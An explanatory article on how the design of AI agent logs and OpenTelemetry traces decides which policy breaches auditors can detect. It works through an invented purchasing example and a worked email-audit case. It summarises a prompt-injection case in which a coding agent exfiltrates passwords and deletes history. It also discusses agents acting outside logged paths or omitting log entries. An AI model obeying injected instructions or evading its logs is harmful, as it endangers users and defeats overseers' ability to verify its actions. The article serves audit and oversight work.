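# How the Design of AI Agent Logs Decides Which Policy Violations Overseers Can Detect

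## What agent logs record and what it means to cross a boundary

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. Agents search files, run code, send messages and place orders, often without a person watching each step. They leave logs of their actions, which overseers read to check whether the agents kept to the rules. How much overseers can find out depends on which actions, and which details of each action, engineers decided beforehand to record. These decisions matter most when a breach has several parts recorded in different logs.

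### What an agent does

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, describes an agent's work as a loop. A user or another program sends a request. The agent's software passes it to the language model, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output identifies a tool to use, such as a database or a payment system. The software calls the tool and feeds the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the task meets a stopping condition, and the agent may then reply to the user.

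The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns that text into an action. A model call and a tool call are therefore separate events, and a log can contain one without the other.

The tool an agent calls may be another agent, to which it delegates part of its task. Some actions also wait for a person's approval. Kasselman and colleagues accept a click on "yes" in the agent's chat window as authorization only if an authorization server also grants a matching permission. This server issues the credentials an agent must show before other systems let it act.

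*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the policy-relevant events that belong in a log: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. There is less agreement about whether to log the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log it, including the plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves it out on the grounds that reasoning text varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that the model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The design instead records the action the model proposed and, in a separate field, the command that actually ran.

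### Who writes the records

Several components can record the same action, and each has access to a different part of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) lists the agent, the authorization server and a gateway, which is a checkpoint, such as a mail server, that outgoing traffic passes through. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds the tool or service the agent acts on, here called the target system.

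| Writer | What it can record first-hand | What lies outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Model calls, tool calls, retries, delegations, clicks in its chat window | What the target system did with the request |
| A gateway | Each request that passes through it, with the contents as sent | Requests that took another route |
| An authorization server | Permissions it granted, refused or withdrew, and who approved them | Whether the agent went on to act |
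| The target system | The effect: an order placed, a file deleted | The instructions and earlier steps that led to the request |

Zhao and colleagues want every record to identify its writer, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. An agent's own log is usually the richest of the four, but it is also the easiest for the agent, or the team that runs it, to get wrong. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore want the target system to log each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. They concede that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened on its side.

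### One record, field by field

Suppose a company has an agent that buys office equipment. The company's policy is that an order above 5,000 euros needs approval from the finance department before it goes out, and that all orders to one supplier on one day count as a single order. Here is an invented record of one purchase:

```
event_id:        ev-3107
trace_id:        tr-88
span_id:         sp-4
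parent_span_id:  sp-1
start:           2026-11-12 14:03:22
end:             2026-11-12 14:03:24
writer:          agent software
agent:           buyer-2
session:         s-512
on_behalf_of:    m.okafor
action:          place_order
supplier:        Norden Office
amount_eur:      6200
approval_id:     ap-19
```

The event is what happened, in this case the placing of an order. Each line is a field, a named slot with a value in it. The schema is the set of rules for which fields, categories and links a record holds. If the schema had no field for the supplier, no order's record would include one.

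Because this record times one operation from start to end, it is also a span. A trace is the set of spans that share one trace identifier, here `tr-88`, and the parent field normally links them into a tree. The order's parent is `sp-1`, which might be the span for the whole task. *A²E* (2026) describes an agent-auditing engine that stores each run this way, with the run at the top and its model and tool calls below.

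If the finance department's approval system also uses the number `ap-19`, an overseer can match its record to the one in the agent's log. An identifier that appears in several records and lets an overseer match them is called a join key. Trace and session identifiers can also serve as join keys if the other system stores them. Real schemas look much like the invented one. For a request from one agent to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prescribes fields for both agents' identities, the task, the permissions, the outcome and the caller's span.

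The record alone does not show whether this purchase kept to the policy. It shows that the agent's software attached an approval number, but the approver, the time of approval and the approved amount are all in the finance system. With both records, the approval rule becomes decidable from the record, meaning that the record determines whether the company's agent kept or broke the rule. Checking the rule about same-day orders also requires the records of every other order to Norden Office on 12 November.

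Both rules are what Nian and colleagues call structural, meaning a machine can check them against the log's fields. A rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on what a text means, and they leave such rules as an open problem. They also prove that, for structural rules, one missing field can make a policy undecidable no matter how many events the log contains.

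OpenTelemetry is an open project for collecting data about running software, and its *Observability primer* distinguishes between logs, traces and metrics. A log is a series of timestamped messages, which need not belong to any particular request. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. A metric is a number that summarizes activity over a period, such as orders per hour. In everyday use, "agent log" covers all the detailed records an agent's work produces, including spans, and the phrase has that meaning here when it stands alone.

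### Three ways to organise the records

A hierarchical schema gives each event one place in a tree of categories. The Norden order, for example, might sit under the purchasing department, then `buyer-2`, then session `s-512`. An overseer can easily pull up everything one agent did, but has to search every branch to find all orders to one supplier.

A faceted schema describes each event on several fixed, independent dimensions, such as department, agent, supplier and type of action. An overseer can search the log by any of these dimensions or combine several, but only those the designer included.

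With a tag-based schema, writers can attach any labels or key-value pairs they like. They can add a label for a new concern immediately, but one team may write "supplier" where another writes "vendor", and a search for either word will miss the orders tagged with the other.

### Who reads them

Overseers look for different things in the same records, and some can access more of them than others. A company's security team looks for intruders and for agents that exceed their permissions. To catch this kind of misuse, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems correlate events across agents, tools and services. A model's developer may also have its own monitoring staff. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI uses one of its models to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, and that the system sends suspicious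 cases to people.

Outside auditors arrive later and know less about the system. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack in which a swarm of agents took part. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to go through them. Regulators are even further removed from the system. They can require records, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act's article on logging does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

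*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that these readers need different views of one record. A developer needs the detailed sequence of steps and errors. An auditor needs the version of the policy in force, the scope of the agent's credentials and any occasion when someone overrode a control. They all depend on what the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, which is how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

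### Boundaries

A boundary is a line between units that are logged or governed separately. A cross-boundary violation is a breach of policy that shows only when someone reads events from both sides of such a line together. The everyday versions are quite mundane:

- Session: the buying agent orders goods for 3,000 euros in the morning and, in a new session that afternoon, another 3,000 euros' worth from the same supplier. The two orders together needed approval, yet neither session's log contains an amount above the limit.
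- Agent: one agent opens a supplier's confidential bid and passes a summary to a second agent, which quotes the price in a message to a rival.
- Account: a customer of an AI service holds two accounts and runs half of a forbidden job under each.
- Department: finance refuses an order and notes the refusal in its own system, while the purchasing department's log shows an order that went through without trouble.
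- Company: an assistant sends a user's address to a delivery firm, an example that Kuehlewind and Birkholz use. If the firm passes the address on, the only record of that is in the firm's own log.

Someone has to match the two sides' records, and the proposals differ on who. The Singapore Consensus assigns the job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture with no central party, in which every participant writes its own records and passes a shared trace identifier along with each request so that an auditor can match the records afterwards. Using the orchestration layer makes sense when one company runs all the agents. When agents belong to different companies, there may be no common operator, and auditors would then rely mainly on the shared identifier, which works only if every company agrees to keep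 it.

### How a record can fail an overseer

A record can fail in six ways, which the following cases show one by one. Distinguishing them is useful because their fixes have little in common.

Some events are never logged. If the company logs only calls to its own purchasing tool, and the buying agent places an order through a supplier's website, there is no record of the order to examine. A better schema does not help, because, as Zhao and colleagues note, no field reveals an event that nobody recorded. Only a second source of records, such as a gateway or the supplier, can expose the gap.

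A log can record an event but omit a field that an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a call to a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back. Anyone counting events would think the log complete, but an auditor cannot tell whether the agent read one customer's file or all of them.

Sometimes an overseer cannot match the entries in two logs, even when both are complete and accurate. For example, if purchasing files its orders by session and finance files its approvals by employee and date, nothing in the logs ties a particular approval to a particular order. The overseer can guess from the times and amounts, but the guess is unreliable when two similar orders go out on the same morning.

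An overseer may find two events, often in the same log, but no record that one led to the other. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user asks it to summarise reports of software problems. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads the user's stored passwords, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history. The log shows a series of tool calls that each look legitimate. It lacks a provenance relation, a record that one piece of data was derived from another, which would connect the hostile report to the actions that followed.

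Such links are hard to obtain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates them the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and query at scale. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, says that software can only infer whether one step depends on another. It also cautions that when a diagram of an agent's run shows no link between two steps, one may still depend on the other, because a missing link means only that no dependency has been established. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a tool that reconstructs links from ordinary chronological logs, but there is not yet a set of known answers for testing the reconstructions.

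A roll-up replaces detailed records with totals for a coarser category, usually to save storage or make reports faster. The line "Buyer-2: three orders, 9,400 euros" is adequate for a monthly budget, but once the company has deleted the records behind it, nobody can tell whether any of the three orders needed approval or whether two of them went to the same supplier.

A log can contain the detail needed to detect a breach even though nobody groups the records by it. Suppose two agents in two departments each order 4,000 euros' worth of chairs from Norden Office on the same day. The log records the supplier, date and amount for both orders, but the company's weekly report lists spending by agent, and both agents are comfortably under the limit. To find the breach, someone has to realize that the supplier might matter and sort the orders by supplier and day.

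## An email audit in which one missing field prevents a verdict

Zhao and colleagues use a constructed example to show what it takes to check a firm's statement against its logs. The firm runs an AI agent that reads the documents in one case folder, summarises them and emails them to people outside the firm. It states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues wrote the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates how an auditor should reason but is not evidence of how often real logs fail.

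### Turning the statement into a policy

Nobody could check the firm's statement as written, because it does not specify which emails it covers, over what period, or what counts as approval. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor and the firm should agree on all four before anyone opens a log.

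The rewritten claim is that every email the agent sent to an outside address with an attachment in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

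This is narrower than the firm's original statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient with a single approval. Someone who took the original statement literally might feel that they were promised more, but the difference is now in writing.

Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent's software writes one, the authorization server records grants in another, and the mail gateway records deliveries in the third. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which also computes the hash of each attachment itself.

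The audit can end in three ways:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email in scope broke P-7. Since breaking P-7 means lacking a grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise a missing grant might only be a missing entry.
- Supported: there is evidence that the logs captured every email in scope, and each email conforms.
- Undecidable: neither of the above holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

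### Five states of the evidence

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain. The auditor can tell from this that the agent could email anyone, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor cannot decide the claim about March, because a configuration contains no emails.

State B adds the three logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's log records grant g-5531. The grant log shows that user Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, for the same recipient and the same hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and computed a matching hash, so this email met P-7. Only the grant log shows who approved what, but the auditor needs the other two logs to tie the approval to a delivery. The claim about all of March stays undecidable until the auditor has matched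 every other delivery too.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log records that Alvarez confirmed it in the chat window but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the grant log, again the deciding record, is complete for the period and contains no grant that covers it. Alvarez may have wanted to send the email, but a click in the chat window is not a grant under P-7, so the email broke the policy. That contradicts the claim for the whole month, whatever else is missing.

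In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, the join key that should link it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error because the grant may well have existed. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

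The loss of the grant log matters more than the missing identifier, because with the log the auditor could probably have found the right grant by matching recipient and hash. The identifier alone would not have helped, since nobody could have looked up the entry it pointed to. Logging the identifier on every send, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, is sensible but would not have allowed a verdict on tx-31. A copy of the signed grant in the agent's log could have, provided the grant identified its approver, because the agent cannot forge the server's signature.

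In State E, the agent's software signs the log, and each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that an auditor can detect later edits. The log passes these checks, but it records only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the case remains undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows who sent it.

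A signature protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal an entry that was never recorded. Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay* (Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested this with 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

### The same-record test

A single test explains all these verdicts. Let *x* be a run, meaning everything that the agent and the people around it did in the period. Let *h(x)* be the record that the run leaves, and *V(x)* the true verdict, kept or broken. Then a policy is decidable from the record only if any two runs with the same record have the same verdict:

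```
if h(x) = h(y), then V(x) = V(y)
```

To prove this, suppose runs *x* and *y* leave the same record, so *h(x) = h(y)*, but the agent followed the policy in *x* and broke it in *y*. Anyone who judges by the record alone must give the same answer for both runs, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

Conversely, if no such pair exists, every possible record goes with exactly one verdict, which an auditor could in principle look up. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, a rule that never returns a wrong verdict must return "undecidable" whenever such a pair exists.

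The test shows how one missing field can prevent a verdict on tx-19. If the server did not record which attachment a grant covered, either in its log or in the grant itself, the auditor could see that Alvarez approved something for this recipient at 10:02:11, but not what. In one possible run, Alvarez approved the confidential report that the agent then sent. In another, Alvarez approved a harmless cover letter, but the agent sent the same report. The three logs would be identical in both runs, although the agent kept P-7 in the first and broke it in the second. More entries of the same kind would not help the auditor tell the runs apart.

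Adding a field can never make a decidable policy undecidable, because two runs that match on the longer record also match on the shorter one, so they already had the same verdict. Deleting fields or rolling records up into totals is risky because it can remove information needed to reach a verdict.

The test also explains why a single email could contradict the March claim, but the agent's own log could never have supported it. For any run in which the claim holds, adding one forbidden email that the agent's software doesn't log would make the claim false without changing the log. Supporting the claim therefore requires a record from someone else that would show any such email.

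The verdict depends on which runs count as possible. Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out but never invent them, and that the gateway and the server accurately record whatever passes through them. State C relies on the assumption that actions are never invented. The gateway identifies only an account, which state E shows people may share, so only the agent's own entry ties tx-23 to the agent. I think the assumption is safe there, since a team has little reason to forge evidence against itself.

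The idea is older than AI agents. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) presents an algorithm for auditing rules that limit the purposes for which an organisation may use data. The algorithm compares all the behaviours that could have produced a log with the behaviours that fit the purpose. If the rule restricts the data to that purpose and the two sets do not overlap, the auditor can conclude that someone broke the rule.

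### What a "required" field is

Nian and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that a structural policy is undecidable from the log if a field it requires is missing from the records of every step in the run that could help decide it. The result applies when the run has at least one such step, which may be an approval.

They remark that this is "not a deep result, but it is a consequential one". If anything, the first half overstates the result's depth, because their proof assumes that deciding a policy needs every required field, which makes the conclusion close to a definition of "required". If "required" just means "mentioned in the policy", the proposition is false, for two reasons.

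An auditor can sometimes infer a missing field from others. P-7 applies to emails that leave the firm, but a log doesn't need a field for "external" if it includes the recipient's address. Nian and colleagues describe a way to recover even the agent's name. Their method slightly skews each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in their main tests, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all agent identifiers. They accept that nobody can recover a field that left no trace.

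The other is that a missing field may make no difference in the run being audited. In the earlier example, the company's agent needs approval for orders above 5,000 euros. If its only order of the day was for 300 euros, it kept the rule, and it does not matter whether the log has a field for approvals.

The proposition also misses some cases because it applies only when the field is absent from every relevant step. The agent's log for March contains some grant references, including one for tx-19, so the proposition does not apply to the month as a whole, even though the missing reference at tx-31 is enough to prevent support for the claim. An auditor would have to apply the proposition email by email.

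The same-record test gives a better definition. A field is required, given the rest of the record, if there are two possible runs that differ in that field, match in everything recorded, and have different verdicts. Under this definition, the proposition is correct and is a special case of the test.

The hard part is then listing the fields, and the proposition gives no help with that. For P-7, which takes only a few lines to state, the list looks roughly like this:

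| Part of the policy | What the records must contain | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| An email with an attachment | Hash of each attachment as delivered | Gateway |
| To an address outside the firm | Recipient's address | Gateway |
| Sent by the agent | Identity of the program that sent it | Gateway |
| Within a grant naming recipient and attachment | Recipient and hashes that the grant covers | Authorization server |
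| Approved by a signed-in person | Approver's account, and whether the agent obtained the grant on its own behalf | Authorization server |
| Before sending | Times of approval and delivery, from clocks that agree | Both |
| Version 3 | Version in force at each time | Whoever maintains the policy |
| Every such email in March | Evidence that both logs are complete for the month | Someone able to test the logs against another source |

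The third row, which is the gap in state E, is easy to overlook. The last row differs from the others because it concerns the logs as a whole. General-purpose lists of fields are not always sufficient either. According to Zhao and colleagues, the minimum audit fields in a current IETF draft include the action requested but not its recipient.

### Counting the policies a log can decide

Nian and colleagues measure decidability with the structural policy decidability rate, which is the share of policies that come out as either kept or broken. Suppose the firm has five rules for its agent. The agent's log is complete, but it has only three fields for each email: the time, the recipient and the attachment size.

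| Rule | Fields it needs | Decidable |
|---|---|---|
| No emails at night | Time | Yes |
| At most 20 external emails a day | Time, recipient | Yes |
| No attachment above 10 megabytes | Size | Yes |
| No document to more than one outside recipient | Recipient, hash | No |
| P-7 | Time, recipient, hash, grant details | No |

The rate is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding the hash raises the rate to 0.8, and adding both the hash and the grant details raises it to 1. Adding only the grant details leaves it at 0.6, because P-7 needs the hash as well. The value of a field depends on which other fields are already in the log, so a firm that tests candidate fields one at a time could wrongly conclude that the grant details are useless.

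The score is useful for comparing two schemas against one fixed list of policies, but much less useful for comparing firms. Every rule counts equally, so P-7 has no more weight than the limit on attachment size. A firm can also raise its score by rewriting its rules. If it splits the ban on night-time emails into seven rules, one for each day of the week, nine of its eleven rules are decidable and the score rises from 0.6 to 0.82 with no change to the log. By convention, a firm with no policies scores 1. Nian and colleagues also admit that they have no empirical guidance on what score is high enough.

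### How far today's agents are from this

Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all of their criteria on a single deployed system. Their evidence that agents are hard to audit is indirect. A scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

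Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe the scanner in *Agent Audit*. It looks for unsafe tool code, exposed passwords and keys, and excessive permissions, so its findings are not about logs. On a benchmark that they built themselves, it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditing, since a log means little if an attacker can make a tool do anything, and they call the findings a proxy. I think it is a weak proxy, because a tool that passes unchecked text to a database may still log every query in full, and a secure tool may log nothing.

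The count may also overstate the number of real problems. When the team scanned another project, the personal assistant OpenClaw, an automatic filter set aside 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. A static scan also cannot show that a problem would occur in a real run. On the Langflow project, *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports no validated vulnerabilities from Agent Audit and 11 from its own tool, which runs the agent.

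The evidence on overhead is more direct. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. That is negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The same group built Aegis, the scanner and the word-choice method, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case.

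They list four parts of the 8.3 milliseconds: extracting the call's contents, a network round trip, classification and checking the policy. They do not list waiting until the record is safely on disk. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) measured a system that does wait, and that refuses to answer if it cannot write the record. At 20 decisions a second, the median decision took 28 milliseconds, and writing the record took about 45% of the server's time. One customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 8.3 milliseconds. The limit per customer could still matter to a company with many agents.

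In a control experiment, Shaw removed this wait, so that the database confirmed each write before it reached the disk, and then crashed the database. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every hash chain still verified. The version that waits lost none, but 287 of its recorded decisions never reached the client and 4,548 arrived after the client's deadline. An entry therefore shows that the system decided to allow an action, but the action may never have run. For P-7, this is another reason to want the gateway's log alongside the grants.

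### Working with an incomplete log

An auditor can still make progress when the log has too little information to decide whether a policy was violated. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, assume that logs are always incomplete. In their model, a log marks every basic statement, such as "Brand is Alice's doctor", as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm, `reduce`, checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest as a new, usually simpler policy.

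One of their examples is a rule on health records. A hospital may send a patient's information to someone only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Say the hospital sent Alice's list of medications to Brand and labelled the purpose "surgery". The log shows that Brand is Alice's doctor, and that Alice never gave consent. Whether surgery counts as treatment is, in their setup, for a person to judge. The steps are:

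```
(Brand is Alice's doctor AND surgery is treatment) OR Alice consented
(true AND surgery is treatment) OR false
surgery is treatment
```

The last line is the residual policy for this message. The full output also keeps the original rule for any messages later found in the log. Suppose the list of doctors is on another site's system. Then "Brand is Alice's doctor" is also unknown, and the residual policy becomes "Brand is Alice's doctor and surgery is treatment". Garg and colleagues call this spatial incompleteness. This is the situation in a cross-boundary violation, and here the residual policy also serves as a list of what to request from the other site.

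They distinguish three further kinds of missing information. A log may lack human judgements, such as the one about surgery. It may lack events that have not happened yet, as when a hospital is still within the 30 days it has to answer a request. It may also lack past events that nobody recorded, which is the concern in state E.

Garg and colleagues prove that each pass of the algorithm ends, that the residual policy is equivalent to the original on every later extension of the log, and that it contains only statements whose truth the log leaves open. To ensure that each pass ends, they restrict how a policy may use "every". A rule about every possible message would take forever to check, so it must include a condition that only finitely many messages in the log satisfy, such as "that the hospital sent". New entries can settle an open statement but can never overturn a settled one. This assumes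 that existing entries never change, so it does not hold for a log that someone can edit.

`reduce` is slightly more cautious than the same-record test. For example, a rule might accept an order if the customer is in the EU and a manager approved it, or if the customer is outside the EU and a manager approved it. If the log shows the approval but not the customer's country, `reduce` evaluates each statement separately and returns "the customer is in the EU or is not". That is always true but looks like an open question, whereas the same-record test counts the rule as decided. A simple clean-up step would catch this example, but such redundancies can be harder to spot in long policies.

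The authors applied the method to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which has 84 clauses about sending information. They estimated that a machine could settle every basic statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of them in another 24. In the remaining 43, a person would have to settle more than a fifth of the statements. The later conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), adds an implementation that ran fast enough for practical use when tested on simulated logs.

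### Violations that show up late

Overseers sometimes can't tell on the day whether a violation has occurred, even though it is obvious a week later. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Meera Sampath and colleagues, 1995) gives a precise account of this for faults in machinery. It models a machine as a finite set of states, with events that move it from one to another. Sensors detect some events but miss others, including faults. The paper's definition of a diagnosable fault adds a deadline to the same-record test. There must be some number *n* such that, once the fault has happened and *n* more events have followed, every run that fits the sensor readings contains the fault.

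They test whether a fault is diagnosable by building a second machine, the diagnoser. It tracks every state the system could be in, given the readings so far, and labels each with whether the fault has occurred. Diagnosis fails if the system could loop forever and produce the same readings whether or not the fault has occurred.

If the email agent's software drops an email's entry from its log, and the gateway reports each night how many emails came from the agent's own connection, the gateway's count won't match the log's that night. The fault is therefore diagnosable within a day's worth of events. If the agent instead sends a document by a route that bypasses the gateway, and nothing downstream ever reacts to it, waiting won't help overseers detect the transfer.

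Diagnosability also lets an auditor rule out past faults. If a fault would always show within *n* events, and the record still fits a fault-free run, then no fault happened more than *n* events ago. An auditor could then support a claim in April that no fault happened in March, which would never be possible with the agent's own log.

Sampath and colleagues assume a finite and complete model of what the machine can do, and nobody has one for an agent that can write and run new programs. An auditor can still use the theory to show that waiting will not settle a question, because this requires only one plausible pair of runs, one with the violation and one without, that would keep looking the same in the log.

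## OpenTelemetry traces as a hierarchical schema

In the email audit, the auditor could match an approval to a delivery only where the logs shared enough details. Software engineers faced this problem well before AI agents, when one click on a website began to trigger work in dozens of separate programs. They solved it with distributed tracing, which gives all the work from one request the same identifier. OpenTelemetry's format for these traces is now the closest thing to a common schema for agent logs.

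### How separate programs build one trace

The first program to handle a request picks a long random number as the trace identifier and opens the root span, which has no parent. Every later span has exactly one parent, the span that started it, so the spans form a tree.

No program needs to see the whole tree. A program that calls another over the network adds a line of context to the request, usually in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised:

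```
traceparent: 00-4f1c09d2a6b87e3390ad5512c7e8f6b4-9b2e71c04d3fa865-01
```

When one program calls another, it sends a `traceparent` header that contains a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the trace. The receiving program copies the trace identifier into its own spans and lists the calling span as their parent. Each program sends its finished spans to a store, which assembles them into a tree.

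The invented purchase from Norden Office was span `sp-4` of trace `tr-88`. The whole trace might look like this, leaving out most of the model calls:

```
trace tr-88
sp-1  invoke_agent buyer-2
 ├─ sp-2  chat                            a model call
 ├─ sp-3  execute_tool search_catalogue
 ├─ sp-4  execute_tool place_order        the 6,200-euro order
 └─ sp-5  invoke_agent shipping-1         buyer-2 delegates the delivery
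     ├─ sp-6  chat
     └─ sp-7  execute_tool book_courier
```

The two agents may run on different machines. The software around `buyer-2` writes the first five spans, and the software around `shipping-1` writes the last two. The store can place the last two spans under `sp-5` only because the request carried the context.

A span can have only one parent, so a tree of spans can't show every cause of an event that has several. For these cases, OpenTelemetry provides the span link, a reference from one span to another in the same trace or a different one. Suppose three departments each request chairs in separate traces, and `buyer-2` places one order for all of them. The order's span could link to all three requests.

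Links are less convenient for an auditor than parent references. The later span normally holds the link, so an auditor who starts from the order can follow it back to the requests. An auditor who starts from a request has to search later spans for a link to it. A link also exists only if a developer made sure the earlier span's identifier was available to the software.

### The conventions for agents

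The basic format fixes a span's identifiers and times and leaves most of the rest to attributes, which are named fields. Semantic conventions are OpenTelemetry's agreed names for spans and attributes. The set for generative AI, or GenAI, includes OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Four kinds of span matter most for agents:

| Span | What it times | Main attributes |
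|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Agent's name, identifier, version and description; model |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | The same, plus conversation identifier, data source and tokens used |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Workflow's name |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name, identifier of the call |

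Each attribute has a requirement level. The operation's name is required on every span. The agent's name, the agent's identifier and the conversation identifier are "conditionally required", so software must record them when they are available or applicable. Software leaves out "opt-in" attributes unless someone turns them on.

The model's standing instructions and the messages it receives and sends are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. Tool call arguments and results are also opt-in, so a default trace of the Norden purchase would show that `buyer-2` called `place_order`, but not the supplier or the amount. Unless a developer added those fields, an overseer could not use the trace to check either of the company's rules about orders.

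The conversation identifier groups the traces of one session. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record the identifier when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may add it. Honeycomb, which sells a tool for searching traces, requires it on every span in a conversation. Software can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions fully and still not meet this requirement, because OpenTelemetry does not list a conversation identifier among the attributes for workflow spans or document-store searches.

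OpenTelemetry recently added a workflow span, which frameworks (the toolkits developers use to build agents) should report only if they can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI can, because it has a separate concept of a "crew". ADK runs its workflows as agents, so it reports `invoke_agent` instead. A team of three agents would therefore appear as one workflow with three agents under CrewAI and as four agents under ADK. A company that limits the number of agents per task would get different counts for the same work.

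### Development status and current version

OpenTelemetry has not declared the conventions stable and gives their status as "Development" on both the overview page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, and the pages for individual spans. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's history of the conventions, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.41 added the workflow span and split `invoke_agent` into separate kinds of span for remote agents and agents in the same process. The conventions have since moved from the main release series to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice on the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and adds that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

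OpenTelemetry's own pages are better evidence about the conventions than secondary reports, some of which treat the conventions as settled. Business Tech Navigator, for example, describes a "standardized span hierarchy" with `gen_ai.system` as its root. But `gen_ai.system` was an attribute, never a span, and according to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

The status affects which records overseers can find. OpenTelemetry asks software that already follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep its existing names unless the operator sets a particular option. One company can therefore have some agents writing `gen_ai.system` and others writing `gen_ai.provider.name`, and an overseer who searches for only one name will miss some of the records.

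### Adoption in late 2026

Large companies have adopted the conventions anyway. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta that exports traces from agents built on its models. The traces follow the GenAI conventions, and the announcement names twelve tools that can receive them, including Datadog, Grafana Cloud and Splunk. Daws's *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added another, Databricks MLflow, by 4 November.

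For two of the three products in the beta, customers set the destination in Anthropic's console, so the traces come from Anthropic's platform and do not depend on the customer's logging code. This gives an auditor a second source of records for model calls. The auditor still needs the other logs, because a tool that runs on the customer's machines can take actions that do not appear in the platform's traces.

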